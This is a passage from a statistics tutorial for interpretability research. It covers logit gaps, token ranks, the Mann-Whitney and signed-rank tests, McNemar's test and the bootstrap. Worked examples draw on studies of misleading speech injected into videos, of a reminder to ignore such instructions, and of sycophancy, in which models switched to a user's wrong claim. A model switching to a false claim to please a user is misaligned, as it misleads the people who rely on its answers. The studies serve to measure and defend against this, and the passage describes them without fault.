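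Changes to wrong answers also need a control, because a random switch will sometimes be correct. With four options, a random switch from a wrong answer is correct one time in three. *GeoPID* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, examined 678 cases in which an intervention changed an initially wrong answer. The new answer was right in 74.0% of them, compared with 34.1% expected from random switching.

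That is strong evidence against luck, but at least two explanations remain. Before the intervention, the models gave their most frequent option 72% of the time, although no option was right for more than 39% of the questions. Afterwards, they gave their most frequent option 54% of the time. The intervention may have helped the models use the image, or it may have weakened a habit of favoring one option that had kept the right option in second place. The ranks of the options before the intervention would help distinguish these explanations. If the right option was nearly always second, removing the habit might have been enough to correct the answers.

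A model's answer can also change from one wrong option to another. Chen and Ghadiyaram compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one fine-tuned on ordinary videos and the other on videos with misleading speech. The first version chose the attacker's option on 924 questions. The second version answered 107 of these differently, and 59 of those answers were right and 48 were wrong. The logit difference between the right answer and the attacker's option could have risen on all 107, but the right answer's rank would show whether it had become the top answer.

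The logit gap on a wrong answer can rise for a statistical reason if the researcher chose the competitor because it scored highest. Suppose Rome and London both have an underlying logit of 12, and each prompt wording independently adds or subtracts 1 for each city with equal probability. The higher of the two will average 12.5 on the first wording, but the same city will average 12 on a second wording. The gap therefore shifts 0.5 toward the target on average, although the model's preference hasn't changed. With ten such cities instead of two, the average shift is almost 1.0.

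A competitor chosen for its high score can score lower in the second run if that run replaces whatever gave it a temporary advantage. This is a particular risk when the intervention changes the prompt. Using the same competitor in both runs does not prevent the bias, because the selection happened before the first measurement. A researcher can choose the competitor using one wording and take both measurements on others, or estimate the bias with neutral rewordings. The same problem affects any group of items chosen for extreme scores, including items the model got right by a narrow margin.

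When the model answers wrongly, the denominator of normalized recovery, the clean gap minus the corrupted gap, can be negative. Suppose the model gets both prompts wrong, with a clean gap of −1.0 and a corrupted gap of +1.0. A patch that lowers the corrupted run's gap from 1.0 to 0 moves the run away from the target, but the formula gives (0 − 1.0) ÷ (−1.0 − 1.0) = 0.5, which looks like half a recovery.

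*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) deals with this by taking the absolute value of the denominator, which turns the score into −0.5. Movement away from the right answer now gets a negative score, but on this item a patch that perfectly restored the clean run would also score −1 instead of 1. The original formula measures how far the patch restored the model's clean behaviour, including its mistakes, while the modified one measures whether the patch favoured the right answer. The formulas differ only when the clean gap is below the corrupted gap, so an item the model gets wrong with a clean gap of −1.0 and a corrupted gap of −4.0 gets the same score from both.

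### Keeping only the items the model got right

Many studies analyse only the prompts a model answered correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues, for example, average some of their patching effects over questions that Olmo answered correctly under both prompts they were comparing. This makes sense for studying how a model produces a right answer. Xu and colleagues wanted to predict how swapping experts would change the scores on any question, so they used a fixed set of 158 questions, whether or not the models could answer them.

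Averaging over only the prompts the model answers correctly gives a different result from averaging over all prompts. Suppose an intervention shifts the logit gap by −0.8 on 60 prompts the model answers correctly and by +0.6 on 40 it answers incorrectly. The average shift is −0.8 on the correct prompts and −0.24 overall. These averages measure different quantities. The first covers only prompts the model could already answer, so it doesn't show whether the intervention could help with the rest.

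Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly also complicates comparisons between models, because each model is then measured on a different set of questions. In the sycophancy study, the original version of Mistral-7B correctly answered 39% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the instruction-tuned version correctly answered 54%. The instruction-tuned version's set must therefore include questions that the original got wrong. A researcher can restrict the comparison to questions both models answered correctly, but this makes the sample easier and less representative.

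It is more informative to keep every item and count the changes in each direction. *Mechanist* calls an item corrected if it goes from wrong to right and broken if it goes from right to wrong, so that

change in accuracy = (corrected − broken) ÷ number of items

The study also reports the break rate, the number of broken items divided by the number that were right at first. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) makes a similar count for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, guided at some tokens by a larger model. The paper counts a problem as right if any of eight sampled answers is right. Corrections were the dominant effect, and establishing that required counting the broken items separately.

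Chen and Ghadiyaram's results show why the rates matter as well as the counts. They tested a reminder that told Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to ignore any instructions in the video. The percentages below follow from their counts and accuracies on 1,585 questions:

| Videos | Right without reminder | Broken by it | Wrong without reminder | Corrected by it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 772 | 28 (3.6%) | 813 | 37 (4.6%) | 9 |
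| With misleading speech | 382 | 14 (3.7%) | 1,203 | 28 (2.3%) | 14 |

On the attacked videos, the reminder was more likely to turn a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. It still produced a net gain because there were three times as many wrong answers as right ones. On the ordinary videos, 65 answers changed, but the net gain was less than one percentage point. The reminder may have had little systematic effect in either condition. Testing a neutral reminder of the same length would have helped settle this.

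In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a clear case of accuracy on individual questions moving back toward the middle. Cacioli compared successive model versions on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers per question from each version. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, overall accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%. Cacioli counted a question as changed only if the difference exceeded what sampling noise would explain. Among questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none got worse, while among those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved.

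Part of this pattern follows from how Cacioli selected the questions. Cacioli left out questions that both versions always got right or both always got wrong. A question that Llama 3 always got wrong therefore stayed in only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once. Even without this rule, accuracy that starts near 0% can hardly fall.

Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to estimate how much change chance could produce. For the Llama versions, 95% of the shuffles produced no more than 229 changes in either direction. The actual update improved 321 questions and worsened 270, more than chance would easily produce in either direction. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 306 questions improved, barely above the corresponding limit of 299, and 254 got worse, which is below it. Reporting only the improvements among questions a model used to fail would have made both updates look much better than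 they were.

### Scores that move when answers do not

The sycophancy study measures both the change in scores and the change in answers, and it shows how a model's initial lead connects them. It tested 13 versions of open models from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question the model answered correctly, the researchers inserted a claim that a particular wrong option was right and recorded

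lead = logit of the right answer − logit of the named option, before the claim

push = lead before the claim − lead after it

The push is the negative of the shift in the logit gap. For the named option to become the model's answer, the push must be at least as large as the lead. Even then, a third option may have the highest logit.

The researchers sorted each model's correct answers by lead and split them into five equal groups. The lead was several times larger in the top group than in the bottom group, while the push from "I think the answer is X" varied across the groups by a factor of two or three at most. The share of changed answers fell steeply as the lead grew, mainly because the push had a larger lead to overcome.

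Post-training multiplied the typical lead over the second-placed option by about 2 to 20, depending on the model family and dataset, usually with much smaller changes in accuracy. Because of these larger leads, the post-trained models changed their answers less often than the pretrained versions, even though wrong claims shifted their preferences at least as much. Counting only changed answers would therefore suggest that post-training made the models more resistant to wrong claims. A low rate of change is not always good, because a large lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

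Comparing models at equal leads avoids this mistake, but the relationship between lead and answer depends on the setting. When the user made the same claim after the model had answered, the trained models switched to the named option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the claim came before the question. OLMo-2's trained versions changed all of their answers with the largest leads, while Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter. A logit gap from a single prompt would have poorly predicted how most of these models behaved in a conversation.

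Chen and Ghadiyaram looked for a similar hidden effect in the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They randomly sampled 200 video questions with four options each and kept the 113 whose inputs were no longer than 300 seconds. At each layer, they applied the model's final scoring step and calculated

specific shift = change in the logit of the attacker's option − average change in the logits of the other wrong options

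The table gives the number of questions with a positive shift at layer 25 of 28. The last column includes only the questions the model answered correctly both with and without the attack.

| Version of the model | All questions | Right in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 105 of 113 | 27 of 28 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary videos | 104 of 113 | 26 of 29 |
| Fine-tuned on attacked videos | 99 of 113 | 28 of 32 |

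The attack moved the scores toward the attacker's option on nearly all the questions, even when the answer stayed right. The shift was smaller where the answer stayed right, partly because questions with large shifts were less likely to keep their right answers and so be in this group. Splitting items by their result after an intervention always creates this problem, but splitting them by their baseline answer doesn't, because it doesn't use the outcome.

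The formula also leaves out the right answer. Suppose the attack raises the right answer's logit by 1.0 and the attacker's option by 0.5, and lowers the other two wrong options by 0.5. The specific shift is +1.0, even though the right answer's lead over the attacker's option has grown by 0.5. The results are good evidence that the attack favoured one wrong option over the others, but they do not establish how often it brought the model closer to giving that option. Measuring that would require the logit gap between the attacker's option and the right answer.

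A candidate's score can also rise more after an edit that leaves the answer unchanged than after one that changes it. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, models chose one of several candidates with short written profiles and explained why they had rejected another. The experimenter then added a sentence to the rejected candidate's profile. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's stated reason for rejecting a film was that its profile did not mention the director's death. Adding that fact made the model switch to the film, and adding an irrelevant sentence did not. But the film's probability rose from 0.055 to 0.079 with the relevant sentence and to 0.089 with the irrelevant one.

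Across the whole study, the choices and the probabilities agreed in direction on all six comparisons between relevant and irrelevant sentences, but disagreed on four of the six comparisons of the sentence's position. The study tested three explanations for the disagreement and found support for none. The probabilities came from a separate request that forced the model to reply with a single letter, while the choices came from ordinary written answers. The disagreement may therefore come more from how the model was asked than from how its preference was measured. Taking the logits, the ranks and the written answer from the same run removes this ambiguity.

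### Joint patterns

The patterns below assume a fixed competitor and a matched random control that does not produce the same shifts.

| Answer before | Logit gap | Ranks | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Falls but stays positive | No change | The target's lead over the competitor shrank without changing the answer. Its lead over the second-ranked token shows how close the answer is to changing. |
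| Right | Falls but stays positive | Target leaves rank 1 | A third token is now the top answer. The model still prefers the target to the competitor. |
| Right | Turns negative | Competitor passes the target | The preference reversed. The competitor is the new answer only if it reached rank 1. |
| Wrong | Rises slightly | Target gains many places | The target gained a little in a dense part of the ranking and may still be far from the top. |
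| Wrong | Rises | Target stays put or falls | The competitor lost ground. This is not evidence that the target became a likelier answer. |
| Wrong | Turns positive | Target passes the competitor | The preference reversed. The answer is now right only if the target reached rank 1. |
| Either | Moves one way | Rank gap moves the other way | The same candidate still leads, and the number of tokens between the two changed. Each candidate's rank and their combined probability show whether both lost ground. |
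| Both groups | Moves toward zero | No change | The model became less decisive overall. There is no evidence of a new preference. |

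## The Mann-Whitney test and the comparisons it fits

Sorting prompts by whether the model's original answer was right gives two separate groups of shifts. The Mann-Whitney test checks whether values in one independent group tend to exceed those in another. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger…*, noted that Wilcoxon had proposed an equivalent test in 1945. Some software therefore calls it the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a different procedure, for paired data.

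### Computing U

Suppose an ablation produces these invented shifts in the logit gap on nine prompts:

| Shift | −2.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rank in pooled list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first step is to pool the two groups and rank the values from smallest to largest. The two shifts of 0.2 share places 5 and 6, so each gets 5.5. MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U Test* gives the formula for a group of m values whose ranks add up to R:

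U = R − m(m + 1) ÷ 2

The wrong-answer group has five values with a rank sum of 32.5. The smallest rank sum that five values can have is 15, so the group's U is 32.5 − 15 = 17.5. Subtracting this minimum makes U zero when every value in the group is below every value in the other group.

U is also a count of wins. Comparing each of the five wrong-answer shifts with each of the four right-answer shifts takes 20 comparisons. The wrong-answer shift is larger in 17 of them, and one tie adds a half. Dividing by the number of comparisons gives a probability:

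U ÷ (m × n) = 17.5 ÷ 20 = 0.875

A wrong-answer shift drawn at random from this sample therefore exceeds a random right-answer shift 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to be higher. The rank-biserial correlation puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

rank-biserial correlation = 2 × 0.875 − 1 = 0.75

Cliff's delta is another name for this quantity. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of code generation, treats values of 0.474 or more as large. A value of 0.474 corresponds to a probability of about 0.74. Such thresholds are conventions, and the probability is easier to interpret.

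The Mann-Whitney test ranks measurements from different prompts, whereas a token rank is a token's position in the vocabulary within a single run. If the measurements are themselves token ranks, the test ranks those ranks. A high U then means that the group's tokens tend to be lower in the model's ordering, because a larger token rank, such as 40 rather than 1, is a lower position.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

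The null hypothesis is that both groups come from the same distribution. Under it, every set of four shifts from the nine was equally likely to be the right-answer group. There are 126 such sets, and 9 of them give a U at least as far from its middle value of 10 as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 9 ÷ 126, or 0.07. The wrong-answer group won 87.5% of the comparisons, but with only nine prompts, that isn't enough to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level.

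Mann and Whitney tabulated these probabilities for groups of up to eight, by which point the distribution of U is almost normal. For larger groups, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *U test* gives the mean and variance under the null hypothesis:

mean of U = mn ÷ 2

variance of U = mn(m + n + 1) ÷ 12

Subtracting the mean from U and dividing by the square root of the variance gives a z-score. A z-score beyond ±1.96 means a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

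Ties reduce the variance. If t of the N values are tied, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − (t³ − t) ÷ (N³ − N), with another such fraction subtracted for each additional set of ties. *Assumptions and testing* (2015) discusses a 1999 comparison of 11 statistics packages, which did not always agree on this test, mainly because they handled ties differently. In the example data, 19 of 24 values were identical, which would roughly halve the variance. According to the post, a test based on ranks isn't very attractive for such data.

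Many shifts in token rank can be zero, as when the target stays at rank 1. When most shifts are zero, the share of prompts where the target's rank changed is a more useful first result than U.

### Skew, outliers and logarithms

The test appeals to people who work with logits and ranks because a few extreme prompts cannot dominate the result. If the largest shift in the example were 300 instead of 3.0, the average wrong-answer shift would rise from 0.88 to 60.28, but U would still be 17.5. Token ranks often include outliers like this.

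U depends only on the order of the measurements, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves it unchanged. If a researcher compares the target's rank after an intervention on two separate sets of prompts, rank and log-rank give the same U and p-value. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose between them, a choice that has a large effect on averages.

Switching from rank to log-rank can change U when the test compares shifts or gaps between two tokens, because the subtraction comes after the logarithm. A move from rank 2 to rank 1 gains one place, and a move from 4,001 to 3,901 gains a hundred. In log-rank, the first gain is 0.69 and the second is 0.025, so their order reverses. Anyone testing shifts therefore still has to choose between rank and log-rank.

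### Equal medians and unequal spreads

People often describe the Mann-Whitney test as a comparison of medians. Hart (2001), in *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians*, explains that it responds to both the location and the shape of the distributions. Consider two invented groups of shifts:

| | 45% of prompts | 10% of prompts | 45% of prompts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | −3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
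| Wrong before | −1 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

The medians are equal, but a random wrong-answer shift exceeds a random right-answer shift 70% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 prompts in each group, the test would almost certainly give a significant result. That result would be correct because wrong-answer shifts do tend to be higher, but it would not show a difference in medians.

The test can be read as a comparison of medians if the two distributions have the same shape and differ only in location. *Analyzing lognormal data* points out that this rarely holds for lognormal data, a common kind of skewed data. It is also unlikely to hold for right and wrong answers, since a target token already at rank 1 can only move down. A 2026 paper on blood clotting, *Randomized approaches for identifiability analysis and model reduction in fibrin polymerization kinetics*, still misdescribes the test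 as one of equal medians, then correctly states its null hypothesis as a probability of one half.

A subtler problem is that U ÷ (m × n) can be close to 0.5 even when the groups differ widely in spread. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) simulated 10,000 pairs of samples, with 1,000 values in each sample, from two distributions centred at zero with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The ratio averaged 0.50. The paper concludes that the test assesses whether the probability that this ratio estimates equals one half. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, take a more permissive view, in which the same p-value can be interpreted differently under different sets of assumptions.

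The choice of interpretation matters in practice because the usual variance formula assumes identical distributions. For the simulated samples, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.0129 for the probability, but the simulation found 0.0155. A test at the 5% level would therefore reject the null hypothesis about 10% of the time, even though neither group tends to be higher.

Unequal group sizes can make this worse. With groups of 1,108 and 211, the false rejection rate could reach about 22% if the smaller group had a far wider spread, and would fall below 1% if the larger group did. The Brunner-Munzel test estimates the same probability but allows for unequal spreads, and *The robusTest package* (2022) offers a corrected Mann-Whitney test that does too.

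### Independent observations

StatsDirect's *Mann-Whitney U Test* lists independence within each sample and between the two samples among the test's assumptions. Comparing shifts on prompts the model got right with shifts on prompts it got wrong meets the second assumption, because each prompt belongs to only one group. Comparing the effects of one intervention on two different sets of questions also meets it. Measurements of the same prompts before and after an intervention are not independent of each other, so they usually need a paired test.

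Even a random intervention can affect right and wrong answers differently, so it helps to subtract each prompt's average shift under matched random interventions before running the test.

Observations within a group are not independent when several come from the same question. Suppose each group has 20 questions, and a researcher measures each question under 10 rewordings that give almost identical values. If the researcher enters all 200 values per group, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.029 for the probability, when it should be about 0.092. A test at the 5% level would then give a significant result more than half the time, even if both groups came from the same distribution. Averaging over each question's rewordings first solves the problem, because it leaves one value per question. *ULV* (2024) extends the test to data with this structure, such as measurements of many cells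 from each person.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which two copies of a model held opposing opinions, and scored how strongly the activations at each turn indicated agreement. They compared scores from established agreement with scores from around the turn when one copy changed its answer to match the other's. Their measure of separation, 2 × |U ÷ (m × n) − 0.5|, is the absolute value of the rank-biserial correlation. The two sets of scores were still distinguishable after the change of answer but grew more alike over the next few turns, which suggests that the internal signal lags behind the stated answer.

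One conversation could supply several of the pooled scores, so the formula for independent data understates how much the separation would vary by chance. The baseline was also lenient, because it is the average separation that chance would produce, and independent data would exceed it by chance about 42% of the time. The trend was similar when reference scores came only from the first turn of each conversation, which removes some of the dependence.

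### Reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used the test on a patching experiment. They gave Llama 3.1 8B each arithmetic problem twice, once asking for written reasoning (a "chain of thought") and once for only the final answer. They copied the activation at one token of the reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, let the model continue, and checked its answer. They repeated this for each reasoning token at about half of the model's layers, and calculated for each problem

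success density = patches that led to the right answer ÷ all patches

The written reasoning had reached the right answer on 1,108 problems and a wrong one on 211. Comparing the densities of these two groups gave U = 191,865.5, so

probability = 191,865.5 ÷ (1,108 × 211) = 0.82

rank-biserial correlation = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64

A problem with correct reasoning therefore had the higher density in about 82% of comparisons. Under the null hypothesis, U would average 116,894 with a standard deviation of about 5,071, so the observed value is 14.8 standard deviations above the mean.

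The independence assumption looks sound here. The two groups add up to 1,319, the size of the test set, so each problem supplies one density. Testing individual patches would have been a serious mistake, because many patches come from the same problem. A separate control in the study found about 65,000 successful patches in a sample of 100 problems, or 650 per problem. At that rate, the full test set would have more than 800,000.

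Mehrafarin and colleagues chose the test because the densities were skewed and the groups were unequal in size. The skew is a good reason to use it: in the incorrect group, the mean density was 12.57% and the median 8.10%. The unequal sizes don't justify the choice, since they make the test more sensitive to differences in spread. That sensitivity doesn't matter here, because the result of 0.82 would be more than nine standard deviations above 0.5 even if the smaller group had a far wider spread.

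The density also counts patches on problems the model already answered correctly without any patch, so it does not measure a before-and-after shift. These problems made up 8.7% of the total, or about 115. Even if all of them were in the correct group with higher densities than every incorrect problem, the probability for the rest would still be about 0.80. Difficulty is a more plausible alternative explanation. Easy problems may tend to produce both correct reasoning and activations that lead to the right answer, and the test cannot separate this from an effect of the reasoning itself.

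### Runs that ended in different answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, grouped runs by the model's final answer. One task combined a factual question with a false claim, for example that the artist George Auriol worked in London, when the model's own answer was Paris. They inserted activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run that converted them into text, and checked which of the two answers appeared in the text. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of activations that yield it, and they subtracted the suggested answer's share from the original answer's. Like a logit gap, this difference compares two candidates within one run, but it covers all of the reasoning instead of one position.

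For each type of prompt, they compared up to 150 runs that ended in the original answer with up to 150 that ended in the other one. They reported U and the p-value but no effect size. With 150 runs in each group, the largest possible U is 22,500, so the probability is easy to recover:

| Model and prompt | U | p-value | U ÷ 22,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, false claim | 21,338.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.95 |
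| Gemma 3 27B, false claim | 20,125.5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, false claim and an instruction to trust the user | 19,733 | 1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ambiguous pronoun in a teacher's sentence | 15,940.5 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.71 |

The last row comes from a second task, in which the model decided whom a pronoun referred to. Its groups may have had slightly fewer than 150 runs, which would make 0.71 a minimum. The p-value is tiny, but the two groups overlap much more than in the factual task, a difference that p-values alone don't show.

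Within each test, the observations come from different questions. The model always chose the most likely next token, so each question produced one run per type of prompt, and that run went into one group. But the same questions could recur under different types of prompt, so the study's 19 tests are not independent of each other. The factual questions also came from only 34 templates, so some of them may produce similar results. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the signed-rank test to compare the same questions under two types of prompt. One Mann-Whitney result for Llama has the same statistic and p-value as one of those signed-rank results (13,438.0 and 2 × 10⁻⁹), so it is probably a copying error.

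These tests show that the internal measure and the final answer are associated, but not that one causes the other. To test for causation, the researchers amplified the representation of the answer the model had not chosen. This moved the logit gap in the intended direction on 67% to 85% of questions, depending on the model, the task and the answer they amplified, compared with 50% expected by chance.

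## Testing before-and-after pairs

When researchers measure the same prompts before and after an intervention, each "after" value is paired with a "before" value. The Mann-Whitney test treats the two sets of values as independent groups. This usually makes real shifts harder to detect, and in some designs it makes chance differences look like effects.

### One data set, two answers

Suppose six prompts have these logit gaps, which are invented:

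| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| After | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Shift | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The gap rose in all six pairs, but the Mann-Whitney test compares every "after" value with every "before" value. The "after" value is larger in 21 of these 36 comparisons, which is close to the 18 expected by chance, so the p-value is about 0.70.

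The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the shifts by absolute size, from 1 to 6, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. All six shifts are positive here, so the sum is 21, the largest possible. (The match with U is a coincidence, since U could have been as high as 36.) If the intervention had no systematic effect, each shift would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the 64 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, are this extreme, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 64, or 0.031.

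The unpaired test misses the shifts, which are all below 1, because the prompts differ from one another by up to 10 logits.

### Correlation within pairs

A formula for the variance of a difference shows how much the pairing matters. In Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, it takes this form:

variance of shift = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

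Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after, and r is the correlation between the paired values. Unpaired tests set r to zero. If the two standard deviations are equal, the unpaired test misjudges the standard error by a factor of 1 ÷ √(1 − r). The last column below follows from that factor for a large-sample comparison of means:

| Correlation | Assumed standard error ÷ true one | Real false-positive rate of a 5% test |
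|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.24 | 0.001% |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.6% |
| 0.38 | 1.27 | 1.3% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| −0.50 | 0.82 | 11% |

The same factors apply approximately to the Mann-Whitney test in large samples, with r as the rank correlation. A false-positive rate far below 5% comes with lower sensitivity. At a correlation of 0.50, a shift has to be 41% larger to reach significance.

Yeh measured such correlations between programs that found grammatical relations in text. For two different methods trained on the same data, the median correlation over ten comparisons was 0.38. For variants of a single method, all 40 correlations were positive and 37 were at least 0.50. An intervention on a language model resembles the second case, because most of the model stays the same. In one of Yeh's comparisons, 49% of the items found by one method were correct, compared with 64% for the other. A chi-squared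 test, which assumes independence, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. A randomization test without that assumption gave a p-value below 0.04.

Negative correlations are rarer, but swapping the order of answer options can produce them. Suppose the target is option A on half the prompts and option B on the rest, and the intervention swaps the two. If the model favours A by 1.7 logits regardless of the options' content, prompts with a high gap before the swap tend to have a low gap afterwards. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 logit apart from this bias, the correlation is about −0.5. An unpaired test would then report a shift about 11% of the time, even though the average gap doesn't change.

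### Reading a published unpaired test

A significant Mann-Whitney result on the same prompts is usually still good evidence of a shift. If the before and after values are positively correlated, the true p-value is probably smaller than the published one. A non-significant result is much less informative. For example, with 100 prompts, a mean shift of 0.2, a standard deviation of 1.2 both before and after, and a correlation of 0.9, the unpaired standard error is 0.170, which gives p = 0.24 in a test of means. The paired standard error is 0.054, which gives p = 0.0002.

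A reader who has both standard deviations and the correlation can redo this calculation. Without the correlation, the reader can't tell from the published figures whether there was an effect, and should not take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

U is still useful as a descriptive statistic. In the six-pair example, 21 ÷ 36 = 0.58 is the probability that a randomly chosen "after" gap exceeds a randomly chosen "before" gap. The shift is therefore small compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, which may be worth knowing even when the shift is certain.

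An unpaired test can be the practical choice when most of the pairs are incomplete. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *NLPStatTest*, describe a 2017 machine-translation competition whose organizers used an unpaired test because few sentences had human ratings for both of the systems they were comparing.

### Signed-rank tests and shifts of zero

The signed-rank test takes the size of each shift into account but limits the influence of any one enormous shift. It assumes that the shifts are symmetric around zero when there is no effect. It also needs more than five prompts to reach the 5% level, because with five the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625.

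A shift of zero has no sign, so Wilcoxon proposed dropping unchanged pairs from the signed-rank test, and software packages still do this by default. This matters little for logits computed at high precision, but token ranks often don't change at all. Suppose an intervention leaves the target's rank unchanged on 94 of 100 prompts and improves it on the other six. The test drops the 94 and gives p = 0.031, as if the experiment had only six prompts. Readers therefore also need to know the share of prompts on which the rank didn't change.

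In 1959, Pratt proposed an alternative that ranks the zeros with the other shifts and then discards them. The six non-zero shifts would then have ranks 95 to 100 instead of 1 to 6. With so many zeros, the remaining ranks are nearly equal, so a large shift counts for hardly more than a small one and the test becomes almost a count of signs.

Neither method helps when the target starts at rank 1 on every prompt, because the target can then only move down and all the non-zero shifts have the same sign. Any disturbance that moves the target on six prompts therefore gives p = 0.031, unless the researcher first subtracts the shifts under matched random interventions.

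As with the Mann-Whitney test on shifts, rank and log-rank can give different results, so researchers should choose one before looking at the data.

### Counting directions and changed preferences

The sign test ignores the size of each shift. It counts the prompts that moved up and the prompts that moved down, leaves out those that didn't change, and compares the counts with what tosses of a fair coin would give. It makes the weakest assumptions of any test here and suits skewed data, but it treats a shift of 0.01 the same as a shift of 5.

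A sign test can give a significant result even when the intervention is unreliable. If 333 of 500 prompts moved the intended way, as in a typical steering experiment, the p-value would be below 10⁻¹², even though the other 167, a third of the prompts, moved the wrong way.

McNemar's test applies the same idea to changed preferences. It uses only the prompts on which the preferred candidate changed:

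McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts on which the model's preference switched from the target to the competitor, and c is the number on which it switched the other way. For small counts, an exact version of the test compares the split between b and c with what fair coin tosses would produce. This is the only test here that gives the same result for logits and ranks, because the logit gap and the rank gap always have the same sign, ties aside.

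The test requires separate counts of the reversals in each direction. A single "logit flip" rate, like the one in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, is not enough, because a rate of 20% could mean that all the reversals went one way or that they were split evenly between the two directions.

McNemar's test works equally well for answers scored as right or wrong. Chen and Ghadiyaram's reminder to ignore instructions in videos changed 37 answers from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong on ordinary videos, which gives an exact p-value of 0.32. On the attacked videos it changed 28 from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, which gives 0.04. The second p-value is below 0.05 but above 0.025, the threshold after correcting for two tests.

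McNemar's test is insensitive because it uses only pairs in which the preferred candidate changes, and most shifts don't change it. In the six-pair example, every gap is positive both before and after, so no pair counts toward the test.

### Tests of the average shift

The paired t-test divides the mean shift by its standard error:

t = mean shift ÷ (standard deviation of shifts ÷ √number of prompts)

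In the six-pair example, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.187, so t is 7.2. The table compares the tests on these data:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney (unpaired) | 0.70 |
| Sign test | 0.031 |
| Signed-rank test | 0.031 |
| Permutation test on the mean | 0.031 |
| Paired t-test | 0.0008 |

The t-test can give a p-value below 0.031 because it assumes that the mean shift is approximately normally distributed. Six prompts are too few to check that assumption. It becomes safer with larger samples, since averages tend toward a normal distribution even when the individual shifts don't follow one.

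A paired permutation test repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen shifts, recalculates the mean, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed mean. Reversing a sign is the same as swapping the "before" and "after" labels on that prompt. Yeh used a shuffling test on the same principle for measures too complicated for a standard formula. With 20 or fewer items to reassign, Yeh's program tried every combination (at most 1,048,576). With more items, it drew 1,048,576 combinations at random.

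The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the mean shift. A program draws prompts at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, keeping each prompt's two values together, and records the mean shift. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form the interval. Drawing "before" and "after" values separately would break the pairs and wrongly treat the two sets of values as independent.

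In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used such intervals to compare methods for finding backup heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the correct name in John-and-Mary prompts lowers the average logit gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads take over. For each method, the researchers removed the main three heads and the eight heads it selected as backups. They then measured how far the logit gap on each prompt was from its value after removing eight backups known from earlier work.

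They resampled 384 prompt-level observations. Randomly chosen heads were 0.248 logits farther from the known result than the heads their own method chose (95% interval 0.158 to 0.336), and heads chosen by a gradient-based method were 1.712 logits farther (1.545 to 1.883). A variant of their method differed from it by 0.003 logits (−0.087 to 0.095). This last interval is more useful than a non-significant p-value because it also shows that a difference of more than about 0.1 logits is unlikely.

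### The dispute over the signed-rank test

Researchers who compare language systems agree that paired data need a paired analysis. They disagree about which one to use, and mainly about what it should measure.

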